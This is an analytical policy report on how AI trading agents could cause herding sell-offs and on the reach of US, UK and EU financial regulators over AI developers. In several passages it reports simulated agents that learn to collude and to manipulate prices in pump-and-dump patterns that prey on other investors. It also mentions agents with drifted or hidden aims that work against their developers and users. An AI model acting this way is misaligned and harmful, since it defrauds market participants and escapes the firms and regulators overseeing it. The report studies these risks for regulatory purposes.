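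The second mechanism doesn't require a threat. In a noisy market, an agent that tries an aggressive strategy may lose money through bad luck, conclude that the strategy is bad and never try it again. If all the agents learn in the same way, they all drop the strategies that would have made them compete. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", and it can persist even in an efficient market.

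Either kind of collusion makes the market less liquid and prices less informative. It doesn't directly cause a crash, but low liquidity makes a steep fall more likely. Later work by the same three economists simulates a market in which agents plan several steps ahead and account for how today's trades will change tomorrow's prices. The market also includes investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and others who would correct the price but have limited money to do so, according to the abstract in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*.

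In slides for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) describes how the planning agents learn to buy together and push the price up, which attracts investors who chase rising prices. The agents then sell together at a profit, and the price collapses. They can also do the reverse, starting with a fall. The DeepSeek agents that sold into falling prices in Wang and Saxena's market would be natural victims, so one group of AI agents could learn to exploit another.

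It is unclear how existing law would treat this. The spoofing case against Navinder Singh Sarao rested on his intention to cancel his orders, and cartel cases usually depend on an agreement. Agents that have only learned that a pattern of trades is profitable have neither such an intention nor an agreement. But the problem has little to do with foundation models as such. These agents learn from trading profits, and a fund or trading firm would normally train them itself, so a rule on how that firm trains and monitors its agents would address the problem where it arises. Researchers would need to repeat the work with agents built on language models to know whether the developers of those models play any part in it.

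### Speed, borrowing and the central banks' own simulations

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann put less weight on whether agents are clever or stupid. In *AI Financial Crises* (2024), they argued that AI acts on weaknesses present in most past crises: firms borrow too much, rush for cash and safe assets under stress, and cannot see each other's true condition. In a crisis, each bank or fund must decide whether to stay or run, and it is better to run first if others are going to run. AI speeds this up, because fast systems that reach the same conclusion from the same data could complete in minutes or hours what used to take days. Kohli cites a later game-theoretic model by the two economists, in which AI also makes crises faster and more severe.

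The effect of a price fall can depend heavily on how much investors have borrowed. A fund that owns $100 million of shares outright can wait out a 9 percent fall and loses nothing if the price recovers that afternoon. A fund that bought the same shares with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans has only $1 million left after the same fall. Its lenders may then force it to sell, which pushes the price down for the next fund. On this view, a thousand retail agents trading without borrowed money are less dangerous than a few at heavily indebted funds, even if the retail agents all sell at once.

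If Danielsson and Uthemann are right, banking and securities regulators already have many of the most useful safeguards, such as limits on borrowing and requirements to hold enough cash. Speed is harder to address. In October 1987 officials had time to telephone banks and urge them to keep lending. Central banks might have to decide in advance when they will lend if AI agents act within minutes.

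Central banks have begun running their own simulations. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) reported on a letter to members of parliament from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. She denied that the bank was waiting to see what happened, and said its tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs in stressed markets. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with others that follow simple fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions.

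BIS's *Project Logos* also aims to find out what makes the agents' decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies that correlation, and which interventions change the agents' behaviour, according to a poster for the project. The June announcement contained no results. Because the project studies how managers divide money between assets, it should help show whether language models keep to moving money between shares, as Kohli's simulated agents mostly do. It is less likely to establish what happens in the four minutes after a false headline.

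### Which remedy fits which cause

The experiments point to five causes of trouble, and financial regulators could deal with most of them through the firms they already supervise.

| Cause | Main evidence | What would help | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rules that sell on the same signal | Kohli | Varied triggers, slower sales, limits on combined selling | Securities regulators |
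| Agents that all sell on the same false news | Wang and Saxena | A second source before trading, automatic halts outside the model | Securities regulators, through brokers and trading firms |
| A fault in one widely used model | Kohli | More suppliers, or a repair by the developer | Financial regulators, through firms or supplier oversight |
| The same misjudgement in most leading models | Ross and colleagues | Different training by several developers | Lawmakers, through frontier regulation |
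| Learned collusion or manipulation | Dou and colleagues | Market surveillance, checks on how firms train agents | Securities and derivatives regulators |

Rules that make many agents sell at once are the clearest case for financial regulation. A wealth manager or broker normally sets the volatility target, loss limit and speed of execution, and the model's developer may not know them. A regulator could require firms to vary these settings between clients without changing the model, but it would have to choose the settings carefully. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3 percent loss kept it from deepening a fall, but a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares at the same point made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales triggered the next.

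A fault in one model is different, because no trading rule can correct it. Only the developer can repair it, and only a wider choice of models can keep it from affecting most agents at once. But this need not require a law on AI developers. A financial regulator could limit how far banks and brokers rely on one model, or use supplier oversight to demand a quick repair. Trading rules can also limit the damage in the meantime. When every supplier in Kohli's simulation made the same error, the changes to the selling rules cut the market's fall from 1.2 to 0.6 percent.

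The best argument for frontier regulation is that most of the leading models share some errors. If models become more alike as they improve, a bank that switches developers gains little, and a financial regulator that orders banks to diversify may achieve nothing. The similarity would come from how several companies train their general-purpose models, and no financial regulator controls that training. But this argument rests mainly on 21 overlapping pairs of models in one study. The evidence for broker and market controls is somewhat stronger, since such controls worked in two quite different simulations, and Kohli's result held under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

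All of this evidence comes from simulated markets, whose designers chose how deep the market was and how the other traders behaved. A regulator could start to check the results against real trading by using the formula for herding, which requires only the sum of the agents' orders. Each broker could add up its own customers' orders, scaled to a common size, and an encrypted system could combine the brokers' totals without revealing anyone's trades. The combined total would reveal joint selling spread across several brokers. Kohli calculates that, with 100,000 customers, adding enough random noise to protect each person's privacy would distort the herding estimate by only about 0.2 percent.

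Measuring how similar the models themselves are would require a different kind of test. Ross and colleagues call for audits of whole populations of models alongside the usual tests of each one. A developer can test its own model before release, but a model that performs well alone may still make the same mistakes as its rivals. Detecting shared mistakes requires testing all the models in the same market situations.

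## United States: the SEC's warning about shared AI models and the limits of its powers

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, warned about shared AI models well before brokers opened accounts to trading agents. In 2023 he predicted that investigators would trace a future financial crisis to a single model or data source that many firms had relied on. He also admitted that the rule the SEC had just proposed would not solve the problem. Three years later, American financial regulators still had little power over the companies that develop these models.

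### Gensler's argument

In a July speech to the National Press Club, *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Gensler (2023) pointed out that AI needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favours large companies. Other companies then build products on a leading model, and data from those products helps to improve the model, which widens its lead. Gensler expected the United States to end up with two or three foundation models, according to *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. ‘will be the center of future crises’* (Morris and Daniel, 2023).

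Firms that rely on the same model get similar signals, so they may make the same trades. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, Gensler (2024) asked an audience at Yale to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one model, the same number of people that an AI assistant is talking to at once in the film *Her*.

The model would belong to a technology company, while most financial rules apply to one bank, broker or fund at a time. If 400 brokers used the same model, SEC examiners could visit each one and confirm that it had tested the model properly, without noticing that all 400 shared a weakness. Gensler called this a "horizontal" issue. He argued that better guidance on managing model risk would help each firm but would not protect the system as a whole.

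Regulators might therefore discover the shared dependence only after a crisis. The Hill's *AI-caused financial crisis ‘nearly unavoidable’ without regulation* (2023) reported that Gensler expected one in the late 2020s or early 2030s unless regulation changed. Later in October 2023, according to the trade publication CFO Dive, he said it was "nearly unavoidable" that financial firms would come to rely on the same few sources of data. That narrower prediction is safer, because firms can share a supplier for years without causing a crisis.

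Gensler was much less specific about the remedy. He called for "new thinking" on rules for the whole financial system. He had raised the problem at the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, and the news site Nairametrics quoted him describing it as "a cross-regulatory challenge". He wanted financial regulators to work together on the risks from foundation models, and did not propose rules on how developers train or release them.

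### Objections to the argument

The economist Tyler Cowen expects the number of models to grow and trading strategies to become more varied as it does. Frazier (2024) explains in *Selling Spirals* that firms with distinctive models should earn more for their clients, which gives them a reason not to copy each other. Firms using the same model can also adapt it with their own data, instructions and limits.

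The simulations only partly support this objection. Ross and colleagues found similar errors in different companies' models. In Wang and Saxena's market, varied investor personalities helped only when there were few agents. Adapting a model seems to make a joint sell-off less likely, but it does not rule one out.

Another objection is that the law already holds firms responsible for the AI they use. Gensler largely agreed, saying that an investment adviser owes clients the same duty of care whether or not it uses an algorithm. At Yale he added that firms should test a model before using it, keep monitoring it, and prevent it from spoofing or trading ahead of customers' orders.

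He also explained the limits of these duties, using a distinction drawn by the law professor Robin Feldman and the former SEC commissioner Kara Stein. Most of the main anti-fraud provisions require intent or at least negligence. They cover a person who programs a model to manipulate prices and a firm that recklessly ignores a foreseeable danger. They are much harder to apply to harm that nobody could have predicted.

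Joint selling by thousands of agents might fall into that last category, since each firm could have acted reasonably. However, simulations published since the speech make such selling easier to foresee, so a broker that ignored the risk in late 2026 would have a weaker defence than in 2024. Even then, a negligence case would compensate for a crash or punish someone for it, without helping regulators find out beforehand how many firms relied on the same model.

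### The 2023 proposal and its withdrawal

The SEC proposed its rule on predictive data analytics in July 2023. It would have covered technology that brokers and investment advisers use when dealing with investors. A firm would have had to check whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' and, if it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

For example, a trading app might learn that a flashing button persuades customers to trade more often. If the broker earns money on every trade, the button helps the broker and may hurt the customer. The broker would have had to remove the button or change how the app used it, and telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough.

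Conflicts of interest have little to do with a crash. A model that gives 5,000 customers the same honest advice to sell has no conflict of interest, but their orders can still push the price down. Gensler acknowledged that the proposal "still doesn't get to this horizontal issue" when a big technology company runs the shared model. The proposal probably would not have covered an outside agent that a customer connects to an account either, because the broker does not use that agent to deal with the customer.

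Opponents attacked the proposal mainly for its breadth. More than a dozen members of Congress called its definition of technology "so vague and expansive that it would include tens of thousands of technologies", such as spreadsheets. Three law professors, James Tierney, Kyle Langvardt and Ben Edwards, thought existing law, if stretched, might already achieve much of what the SEC wanted. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins.

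At the same time, the SEC withdrew a lesser-known 2022 proposal that was more relevant to shared models. It would have required investment advisers to check and monitor outside companies that performed important functions for them, and to report information about those companies to the SEC. The SEC could then have counted how many advisers depended on the same supplier. This would have answered part of Gensler's complaint that regulators could not see the shared dependence, though it would not have given the SEC authority over the supplier.

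### What the SEC can do about a developer

The SEC supervises firms by category. *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* lists brokers and dealers, exchanges, clearing agencies and transfer agents, which keep records of who owns a company's shares. The SEC also supervises investment advisers. A company outside these categories does not have to register or accept routine inspections.

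Of the types of firm the SEC regulates, an AI developer could come closest to being an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people whose business is to advise others about securities for pay. It excludes publishers of genuine publications for a general audience, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. An AI agent that has information about a customer's savings and chooses trades to suit that customer gives more personal advice than a newsletter does.

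The developer could reply that it sells a general tool and the customer chooses to trade with it. That argument would be more convincing for a chatbot subscription than for a product sold as a stock-picking agent. A developer that took a fee for each trade would also risk counting as a broker, since brokers are in the business of carrying out trades for others.

Registration would still do little about herding. An adviser's main duties are to its own clients, and selling a falling share may be in every client's interest. The SEC could inspect the advice business, but registration would not give it a general right to approve new models.

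The SEC has some power over companies it does not supervise. It can bring a fraud case against anyone who deceives investors and subpoena documents during an investigation. After a crash, it could demand a developer's records and find out what the agents had done. But it could not order the developer to retrain the model merely because the agents had all made the same mistake.

### Bank regulators and their hold on suppliers

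Bank regulators can go further under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 (in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*), which applies when a bank hires another company to perform certain services. The bank's federal regulator may examine and regulate that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises, and the bank must tell the regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. The regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that they already examine banks' significant suppliers.

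This is the closest American equivalent to supplier oversight, and it can create duties for the supplier. In 2021 the three agencies adopted a rule requiring companies covered by the act to notify their bank customers when a computer incident seriously disrupts a service for four hours or more. The agencies could try a similar rule requiring AI developers to warn banks before changing a model the banks use.

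They would first have to show that the developer provides a service the act covers. Covered services include bookkeeping, statistical and similar work for banks. A model that forecasts bond prices for a bank's trading desk might count as statistical work, but general access to a chatbot would be harder to classify that way. The power also applies only to the service for the bank, not to the same developer's sales to hospitals or to an agent that a retail investor connects to a brokerage account.

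So far supervisors have mostly dealt with AI by questioning the banks. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions checks. The examiners also asked about suppliers, subcontractors, kill switches and plans for failures. US officials met with banks in April about Anthropic's Mythos model, and on May 1 the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said regulators were considering how to supervise its use (Roland, 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says*).

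The three agencies revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". Better Markets (2026), responding to questions from House Democrats, objected that the guidance now covered familiar statistical models but not the systems that regulators understood least.

Other financial regulators lack even this power over suppliers. The National Credit Union Administration cannot examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, and the GAO has asked Congress to consider giving it that power. Better Markets sees a similar gap at the SEC, but named only the regulators of credit unions and housing finance when it recommended new examination powers.

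### The stability council and the 85 percent test

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for risks that individual regulators might miss. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. The council can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires the votes of two thirds of the voting members, including the secretary, which is seven votes when every seat is filled.

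According to the U.S. Code, the council may consider how concentrated a company's activities are and how closely they connect it to others, which seems to suit Gensler's problem. But the council can designate only a "nonbank financial company", meaning one with at least 85 percent of its annual revenue or assets related to financial activities.

Suppose an AI developer earns $50 billion a year, including $10 billion from banks, brokers and funds. Even if all of that $10 billion counted as financial revenue, it would be only 20 percent of the total, and the developer would need 85 percent, or $42.5 billion, to qualify. Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, the leading portfolio insurance firm in 1987, would probably have qualified because almost all its business was managing money or helping others to do so.

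The law also lets the council bring a company's financial activities under supervision if the company organises itself to avoid being supervised. That power would not apply to an AI developer just because it has customers in every industry.

| Authority | Main reach | What it can do about an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Brokers, exchanges, advisers and other registered firms | Investigate it and sue for fraud; supervise it only if it acts as one of these firms |
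| Federal Reserve, OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Banks, and certain services that others perform for them | Examine and regulate a covered service to a bank |
| Credit union regulator | Credit unions | No power to examine it as a supplier |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Companies that pass the 85 percent test | Identify it as a risk, but not place it under supervision |

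These powers are a poor match for how people use trading agents. Bank regulators have the most power over suppliers, but the FMSB review found that firms in wholesale markets were not using generative AI to trade directly. Retail investors, by contrast, were handing control of their accounts to trading agents, through brokers supervised by an agency that cannot examine the developer.

Besides designating companies, the council can recommend tougher standards to its member agencies and report gaps in the law to Congress. Through the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, it can require banks and other financial companies to submit reports on possible threats to stability. It could probably use this power to ask which AI models these companies rely on and for what. According to Frazier, the International Monetary Fund has urged regulators to collect information about AI from financial firms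 that are not banks.

Such a survey would address Gensler's claim that nobody can see the shared dependence, and it would need no new statute. It would miss many of the agents that retail customers use, because a broker may not know which model a customer's agent uses. The council could ask brokers to start recording the model.

### Bills in Congress

The best-known attempt to change the law was the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced in December 2023. It would have required the stability council to coordinate regulators' work on AI threats. It would also have amended the main law on securities trading, a change Gensler described as "essentially imposing strict liability" on anyone who "deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model, unless the person had taken reasonable steps to prevent the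 harmful conduct.

Under strict liability, the SEC would not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law or was careless. A broker that ran its own agent would clearly have deployed it. A developer that connected its model to a brokerage might have "caused" the deployment, but it would have a much better defence if a customer had written the connection without the developer's knowledge. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

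Even this bill would not have been frontier regulation, because it covered the use of AI in securities markets and did not require developers to test models before public release. A later bipartisan proposal, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act of 2025, would instead let financial firms try out AI projects under relaxed rules agreed with their regulators.

Groups that want stricter rules also tend to place responsibility on the financial firm first. Better Markets argues that injured customers should be able to hold the firm that used the AI responsible, and that the firm should then be able to recover its losses from the supplier or developer that introduced the defect. This would give developers a financial reason to fix dangerous faults, but it works best when there is an identifiable defect. If 50,000 AI agents each make a defensible decision to sell, it is hard to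 say which company should pay.

### The June 2026 letter and the official response

On June 23, 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened accounts to outside agents, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to Atkins. They complained that AI companies had operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework" while their systems made or enabled investment decisions. They asked 13 questions and wanted answers by July 31.

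The lawmakers asked what liability a developer bears when its agent trades for a retail investor, and when the developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had studied herding among agents trained on similar data, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in the proposal it had withdrawn a year earlier.

The signatories were in the House minority, so they could not force the SEC to respond. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no public reply by August 13. The SEC may have answered privately, as agencies sometimes do.

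Atkins had already accepted in the spring that errors could spread "at an alarming speed" if many firms adopt the same tools, a concern close to Gensler's. But he also said that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use.

That principle is clear when a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers, but less clear when a customer connects another company's agent to their account. The broker must still check the orders under the market access rule, but it can argue that the customer deployed the agent. Few customers can test a foundation model. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA had warned brokers about agents that act without human approval, but it supervises only its member firms, so it could not settle the developer's responsibilities either.

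The Treasury has focused on helping financial firms adopt AI. It held the first roundtable of its AI Innovation Series on March 4, 2026, with banks, insurers, technology companies and regulators. Participants warned that failing to adopt AI could itself threaten financial stability, for example by leaving banks unable to stop AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), the Treasury and the stability council would draw on the discussions in making recommendations on "barriers to innovation".

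Some of the participants' requests could also help with trading agents. Participants wanted common standards for how agents at different firms deal with each other, and a confidential way to report incidents without punishment. A bank could then report that an update had made its agent sell unexpectedly, and regulators could check whether other banks had seen the same thing. Participants also asked regulators to avoid prescriptive rules.

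The stability council named AI as a vulnerability in its 2023 annual report. By August 2026 it had no nonbank companies under designation and was planning changes that Better Markets expected to make new designations "all but impossible". The changes would make little difference to AI developers, since most fail the 85 percent test anyway. They would matter more for a large, heavily indebted fund whose AI agents could spread losses to its lenders.

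## Britain and the European Union: financial oversight of AI suppliers

American financial regulators cannot place most AI developers under supervision, because finance provides too little of a developer's revenue to meet the 85 percent test. Britain and the European Union have no such test. They can oversee a technology company as a supplier because banks, brokers and exchanges depend on it, however many customers it has outside finance. But both systems grew out of worries about cloud outages and cyberattacks, and a herding crash could happen without either, since the shared model could be working normally while every agent sells.

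### Britain's test for a critical third party

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, has monitored reliance on outside suppliers since 2017 and on cloud companies in particular since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that growing dependence on a few of them could threaten stability unless regulators had more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created the critical third party regime in 2023.

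The Treasury decides which companies to designate under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended. It can designate a company that serves regulated financial firms, exchanges, clearing houses or payment systems, but only if "a failure in, or disruption to" those services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are, and how many firms and what types of firms use them. It must also consult the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and give the company time to object. The PRA, which is part of the Bank, supervises banks and insurers, while the FCA oversees markets and firms' conduct.

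The regulators' rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but the Treasury designated no suppliers for another 18 months. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, according to the government's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They cover the cloud businesses Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK.

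Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the Treasury designates individual legal entities, and the regulators oversee only the systemic services those entities provide to finance. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the four, although most firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models. The Treasury expects to add companies but wants "only a small number" in total, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). In late November the Financial Policy Committee still said the regime might help "as dependencies on AI providers develop", which suggests the Treasury had not yet designated a specialist AI developer.

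A designated company must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, especially during a major incident, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains. Banks remain responsible for choosing and monitoring their suppliers. According to JD Supra's *UK Regulators Publish Final Rules for Critical Third Parties*, the regulators can apply the rules to companies based overseas. This matters because most leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

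The statute gives the regulators strong powers over a designated company. They can demand documents, commission an expert report and open an investigation. They can also direct the company to do, or stop doing, anything they specify, if this would advance one of their objectives. If the company breaks a rule, they can censure it publicly and restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but the statute does not let them fine it.

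### The charge of "wait and see"

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter dated April 1. The letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), listed years of surveys, guidance and meetings with firms. She agreed stress tests were useful but did not promise a separate one for AI. Instead, the Bank would include AI scenarios in its wider testing and work with foreign partners on simulated trading agents, research that became Project Logos. She also wrote that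 an AI supplier could be eligible for designation if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. This follows the wording of the statute and leaves open what happens when the service works but the model's output is bad.

The Bank had some evidence for its patience. It thought financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. The journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, had told MPs much the same in October 2025. But Breeden also warned in her letter that the risks could grow quickly, and the Bank had no results yet from its work on herding. The parliamentary committee's criticism applies better to the Treasury, which had held the power to designate since 2023 without using it. The July designations met the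 committee's deadline for cloud companies but not for AI developers.

Hillier, the committee's chair, welcomed them anyway. According to HSF Kramer, she said there "may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms. This was a milder position than her committee had taken in January.

### Breeden's market-wide kill switch

In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, on June 30, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents might respond similarly to the same trigger and deepen a market fall, especially if their objectives had drifted from their original ones. Regulators would therefore need to ask whether the financial system could "observe and contain" the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm used its models properly.

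She suggested that researchers could explore controls similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a rule or a timetable.

A circuit breaker stops all trading, while a kill switch for one faulty model would let other investors keep buying. To use the kill switch, an exchange would have to know which orders came from that model. British and EU order records identify the algorithm a trading firm used, but not the underlying foundation model. If market makers relied on the same model, switching it off would also remove many buyers.

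A kill switch that did not depend on a price limit could stop a sell-off like the one in Wang and Saxena's simulation, which the price bands missed. But officials would have only minutes to work out which model was at fault, so they would probably have to agree on automatic triggers in advance, such as a sudden rise in one-way selling by agents that share a model.

Breeden also accepted a criticism resisted in the April letter, saying, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." She added that firms could not realistically keep a person involved in every action an agent takes.

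### The November judgement

On November 19 the Financial Policy Committee concluded that the critical third party regime "would only partially address some risks relating to frontier AI", according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). The committee did not say which risks, but it had been discussing cyberattacks, agents that act against the aims of their developers and users, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

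One likely gap is open-weight models. If a bank runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer may not provide it with any ongoing service, so there may be no supplier to designate. The bank's own supervisor could still limit how it uses the model.

The committee asked for no new powers over AI developers in this part of its discussion. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA would "continue to assess" the systemic risks that AI suppliers pose. The committee also said that rigorous testing of models, including by specialists such as the government's AI Security Institute, was important for using them safely. The institute is outside finance, and the committee cited it as a source of expertise, not as a regulator.

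From March 18, 2027, financial firms must report their important outside suppliers under common rules. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank should then be able to see when many firms depend on one AI developer, which Gensler said American regulators could not do. Firms may still miss an indirect dependence, for example if they buy a trading tool without learning which model it uses.

### Hall's proposals for testing trading agents

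In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) had described in more detail what financial regulators might ask of trading agents. He used two imaginary agents to explain the risks and stressed that he was describing a possible future, not the market at the time.

The first, "Val", buys assets that look cheap and sells those that look expensive. If it outperforms people, investors move their money to it and human traders leave. Prices become more accurate in normal times, but the market loses the variety that helps it absorb a shock. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that almost collapsed in 1998 after other firms had copied its methods. He also worried that a tiny change in prices could flip an agent from buying to selling. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network classified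 it as a gibbon with high confidence.

The second agent, "Flo", makes money by predicting what other traders will do. It might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and start making shocks worse. This behaviour wouldn't show on an ordinary day, so a firm could use the agent for years before finding out.

Hall wanted firms to test agents extensively alongside other agents in a simulated market, and to give each agent strict loss limits and a kill switch. He suggested training agents on regulators' rule books, using a method Anthropic published in 2022 that teaches a model to follow a written set of principles. He also wanted firms to use stress tests to look for inputs that make an agent behave badly, and for hidden aims that could amplify a crash. Firms would have to repeat the tests, because agents can forget their training or change as they learn from each other.

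He placed the responsibility on the manager who chooses to use the agent. That suits an agent that a trading firm trains itself, which is mostly what he had in mind, but a firm that rents a foundation model has less control over it.

| Hall's proposal | Could a firm do it with a rented model? |
|---|---|
| Tests in a simulated market | Yes, but it would have to guess how rivals' agents behave |
| Loss limits and a kill switch | Yes, in software outside the model |
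| Training on the rule book | Partly, through instructions or any further training the developer allows |
| A search for hidden aims | Partly, by observing behaviour; only the developer can normally examine the model itself |
| Repeated tests | Yes, if the developer announces changes |

Loss limits also need care. Hall noted that similar stop-loss rules can cause firms to sell together, as the agents later did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

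Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The dangers were much the same as in 2024, but several retail brokers had since opened their accounts to agents.

### The EU's resilience act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage the risks from their technology and creates EU-level oversight of the most important suppliers. The EU's three financial supervisory agencies, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate these suppliers together, and one agency then leads the oversight of each supplier.

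The agencies consider how a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services. They also look at which firms depend on the supplier, whether those firms use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. The definition of a technology service is broad, and paid access to a foundation model over the internet would very probably qualify.

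The agencies published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025, according to HSF Kramer. It includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM and SAP. It also includes consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini, telecoms companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and the data suppliers Bloomberg and LSEG. Some of these companies or their parents develop AI models, but the list includes no specialist developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or France's Mistral.

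The lead agency can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow a recommendation or explain why it won't, and the agency can publicise a refusal. The supplier faces daily penalties if it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but not if it rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts.

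| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury | Three EU supervisory agencies together |
| First designations | Four companies, July 2026 | 19 companies, November 2025 |
| Specialist AI developer among them | None | None |
| Main way to change a supplier's conduct | Binding rules and directions | Recommendations |
| Last resort | Restrict or ban its services to financial firms after a breach | Order financial firms to stop using it |

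### A crash without an outage

Suppose 40 British brokers and fund managers build trading agents on one developer's model. The developer releases an update that makes the model more likely to treat unconfirmed reports as true. A week later a false story about a bank appears, and the agents sell. The developer's computers answer every request on time, and nobody has hacked them.

This alone would probably not meet the British test for designation. The service did not stop, so "disruption" does not fit well. The Treasury could argue that such poor answers from the model are a "failure in" the service. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the FCA took a similarly broad view in 2024, saying the regime could cover the systemic use of a common AI model, for example where there are concerns about biased data or "model robustness". The developer would reply that it supplied the model as promised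 and that the customers chose to trade on the model's answers.

The answer changes if the Treasury has already designated the developer for another reason. For example, banks might use the same model to detect fraud, so that an outage would stop payments. The Bank of England's power to direct a designated company does not depend on an outage. The Bank could rely on its objective of protecting financial stability to order the developer to restore the previous version for British financial firms. The order could take effect immediately if the Bank reasonably thought this necessary. A developer that obeyed an order meant to reduce a threat to the financial system would also be immune from claims for damages, including those from customers who preferred the new version.

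The regulators, however, have described a narrower purpose. The FCA said oversight is "limited to the resilience of the services" that suppliers provide to UK financial firms. Their joint guidance, the Bank of England's *SS6/24* (2024), tells suppliers to interpret their duties in light of the risks of failure or disruption. A developer could use these statements to challenge an order before the Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulators' decisions. The regulators would have a good case based on the wording of the statute, but they have not yet tried to use the power this way.

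An order to restore an earlier version of the model is easier to defend than an order to retrain it. The developer has already tested and sold the earlier version, and the regulators can present the change as restoring a reliable service. Retraining could take weeks, and an official at the Bank is unlikely to know what training would produce better judgement about news. A rule requiring advance notice of updates would be even easier to defend, because the regulators already expect critical suppliers to manage changes safely.

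The power to ban a supplier is a weak threat in this case. Regulators can use it only after a breach, and only if they are satisfied that the ban will not endanger financial stability. The more banks rely on the model to detect fraud, the harder it would be to cut them off from it.

DORA gives the EU agencies less direct control. They could recommend that the developer test updates with banks first or keep older versions available. The act's definition of concentration risk supports such recommendations because it covers an unspecified "shortfall" at a supplier as well as a failure or loss of service. But the developer could refuse, and regulators would then have to act through the financial firms.

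Both systems would leave out part of the risk from retail trading. Because they apply to services for financial firms, they cover an agent that a broker builds for its customers, but generally not one that a customer connects to an account, since its developer is serving the customer rather than the broker. If a crash began among agents of the second kind, the authorities would have little to use beyond their powers over brokers and exchanges.

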